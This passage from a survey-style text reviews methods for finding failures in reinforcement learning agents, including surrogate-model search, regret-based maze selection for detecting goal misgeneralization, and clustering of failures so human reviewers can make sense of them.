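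Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, alter situations to raise the probability of failure estimated by a failure predictor. They found 50% more failures than earlier techniques did, and the failures were 78% more diverse on average.

However, records from training can be out of date. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran 4,547 recorded situations with the final version of a parking agent. The agent succeeded in 71 situations recorded as failures and failed in 20 recorded as successes. They also point out that a search that starts from known failures may find the same ones again. Their program learns to predict the whole episode, including the agent's actions, not only its outcome. On three tasks, its best versions found 22% to 79% more new failures than the strongest alternatives with the same number of simulator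 runs.

Lin and colleagues rely on people's knowledge of the task. Their program first tests situations that a person would consider hard, such as a pole that is already moving fast. It spreads the remaining tests evenly, because an agent can manage a hard task and fail at an easier one. They found some failures that filled whole regions of the possible situations, which starting with hard tasks helps to find, and others at isolated points, which the even spread helps to find. The method took less than half as much effort as random testing.

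*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) doesn't depend on the agent's values either. In Super Mario Bros., a program searches for a way through the level and backs up whenever it reaches a dead end. The states where it backs up are dangerous, and testers can check what the agent does there. Such a search could find a danger that the agent doesn't recognize, if the simulator contains it.

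### Seeking out regret

A program that looks for low scores may choose tasks that no agent could solve. Choosing tasks by regret avoids this problem, as the table shows for the mouse that always goes to the top left corner.

| Maze | Best possible score | Mouse's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

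Only the second maze reveals the wrong goal. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, programs that chose mazes by regret mostly picked mazes like it far more often than they came up in ordinary training. A person could look through the chosen mazes to find out what the mouse had learned.

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible score in a maze, which is usually estimated as the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in that maze, its best score and its current score are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero too. A failure that happens every time can therefore be harder to detect than an occasional one. This kind of estimate worked badly in a task with keys and chests, where the agent was unlikely to earn a high score by chance in the mazes that would reveal its failure.

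Some regret is also unavoidable. If a mouse can't see which of two corridors contains the cheese, it will sometimes choose the wrong one, however well it has learned. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program that maximizes regret can end up choosing only levels where the agent can't improve. A reviewer would then see many failures that nobody could fix and miss avoidable ones with slightly lower regret.

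Testers can try every situation when there are few of them. Brown and Young ran each agent in 100 mazes for every pair of 24 objects, and these 27,600 episodes showed which objects the agent preferred across all the pairs. Brown and Young also showed that training an agent on the same two goals in the opposite order could change its preferences considerably. When people can read the policy, as with the decision tree in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), they can work out from it which changes to test, instead of searching for them.

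### What reviewers have to work with

A search can produce too many failures to watch, many of them nearly identical. *Dynasto* (2026) reports about 200 distinct failures for each of two self-driving systems. A program grouped these failures into about 12 patterns, such as unsafe lane changes, and the researchers then watched videos from the groups to check that the tested car was at fault. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a program that sorted videos of crashes by human drivers into readable categories, including rare ones such as crashes caused by poor visibility.

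*Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes simulating what might happen next, grouping the outcomes by expected reward, and telling the driver in words what could go wrong and how likely it is. A driver who has to take over needs this kind of warning. But the grouping can hide differences, because hitting a cyclist and hitting a parked truck could have the same reward, and the program would then put them in one group.

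Reviewers also need to know how common each kind of failure is. Someone who watches 12 crashes in a row may conclude that a car is hopeless even if it crashes only once in 10,000 trips. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the frequency of each kind of failure with a description and video. For failures found by a directed search, the frequency would have to be a corrected estimate, not a count of the clips. To show successes as well as failures, Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese in 122 places in the same maze and colored each square by the mouse's average score with the cheese there.

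Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. A program that looks for crashes won't report a car that drives safely to the wrong address, and goal misgeneralization often looks like this. Automatic checks can also record a failure when the agent wasn't at fault. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a review of 142 failed trials by an agent controlling a simulated robot, which attributed only 61 to the agent. In some of the others, the instruction was ambiguous, and the agent had followed a different reading from the one the check required. Booth and colleagues examined 84 handwritten digits that a classifier had confidently got wrong according to the test data, and found that 60 of them were mislabeled.

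There is little evidence on how well people use the results of such searches. Rupprecht and colleagues interpreted their own findings, as did Zhou and colleagues, who leave the design of a user interface to future work. The most similar study of reviewers, *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), didn't involve reinforcement learning. Its ten participants used a tool called Deblinder to read reports of an AI system's mistakes, guess what the mistakes had in common and test their guesses on more examples. All of them found the extra examples useful, and many of their guesses overlapped. The users of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in Amitai and colleagues' fault-finding study had wanted a similar way to test their ideas.

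The closest evidence for reinforcement learning comes from Solomon and colleagues' study. Seeing the grid where two policies differed most helped people reject harmful updates, but the study didn't test whether they could predict where a policy would fail.
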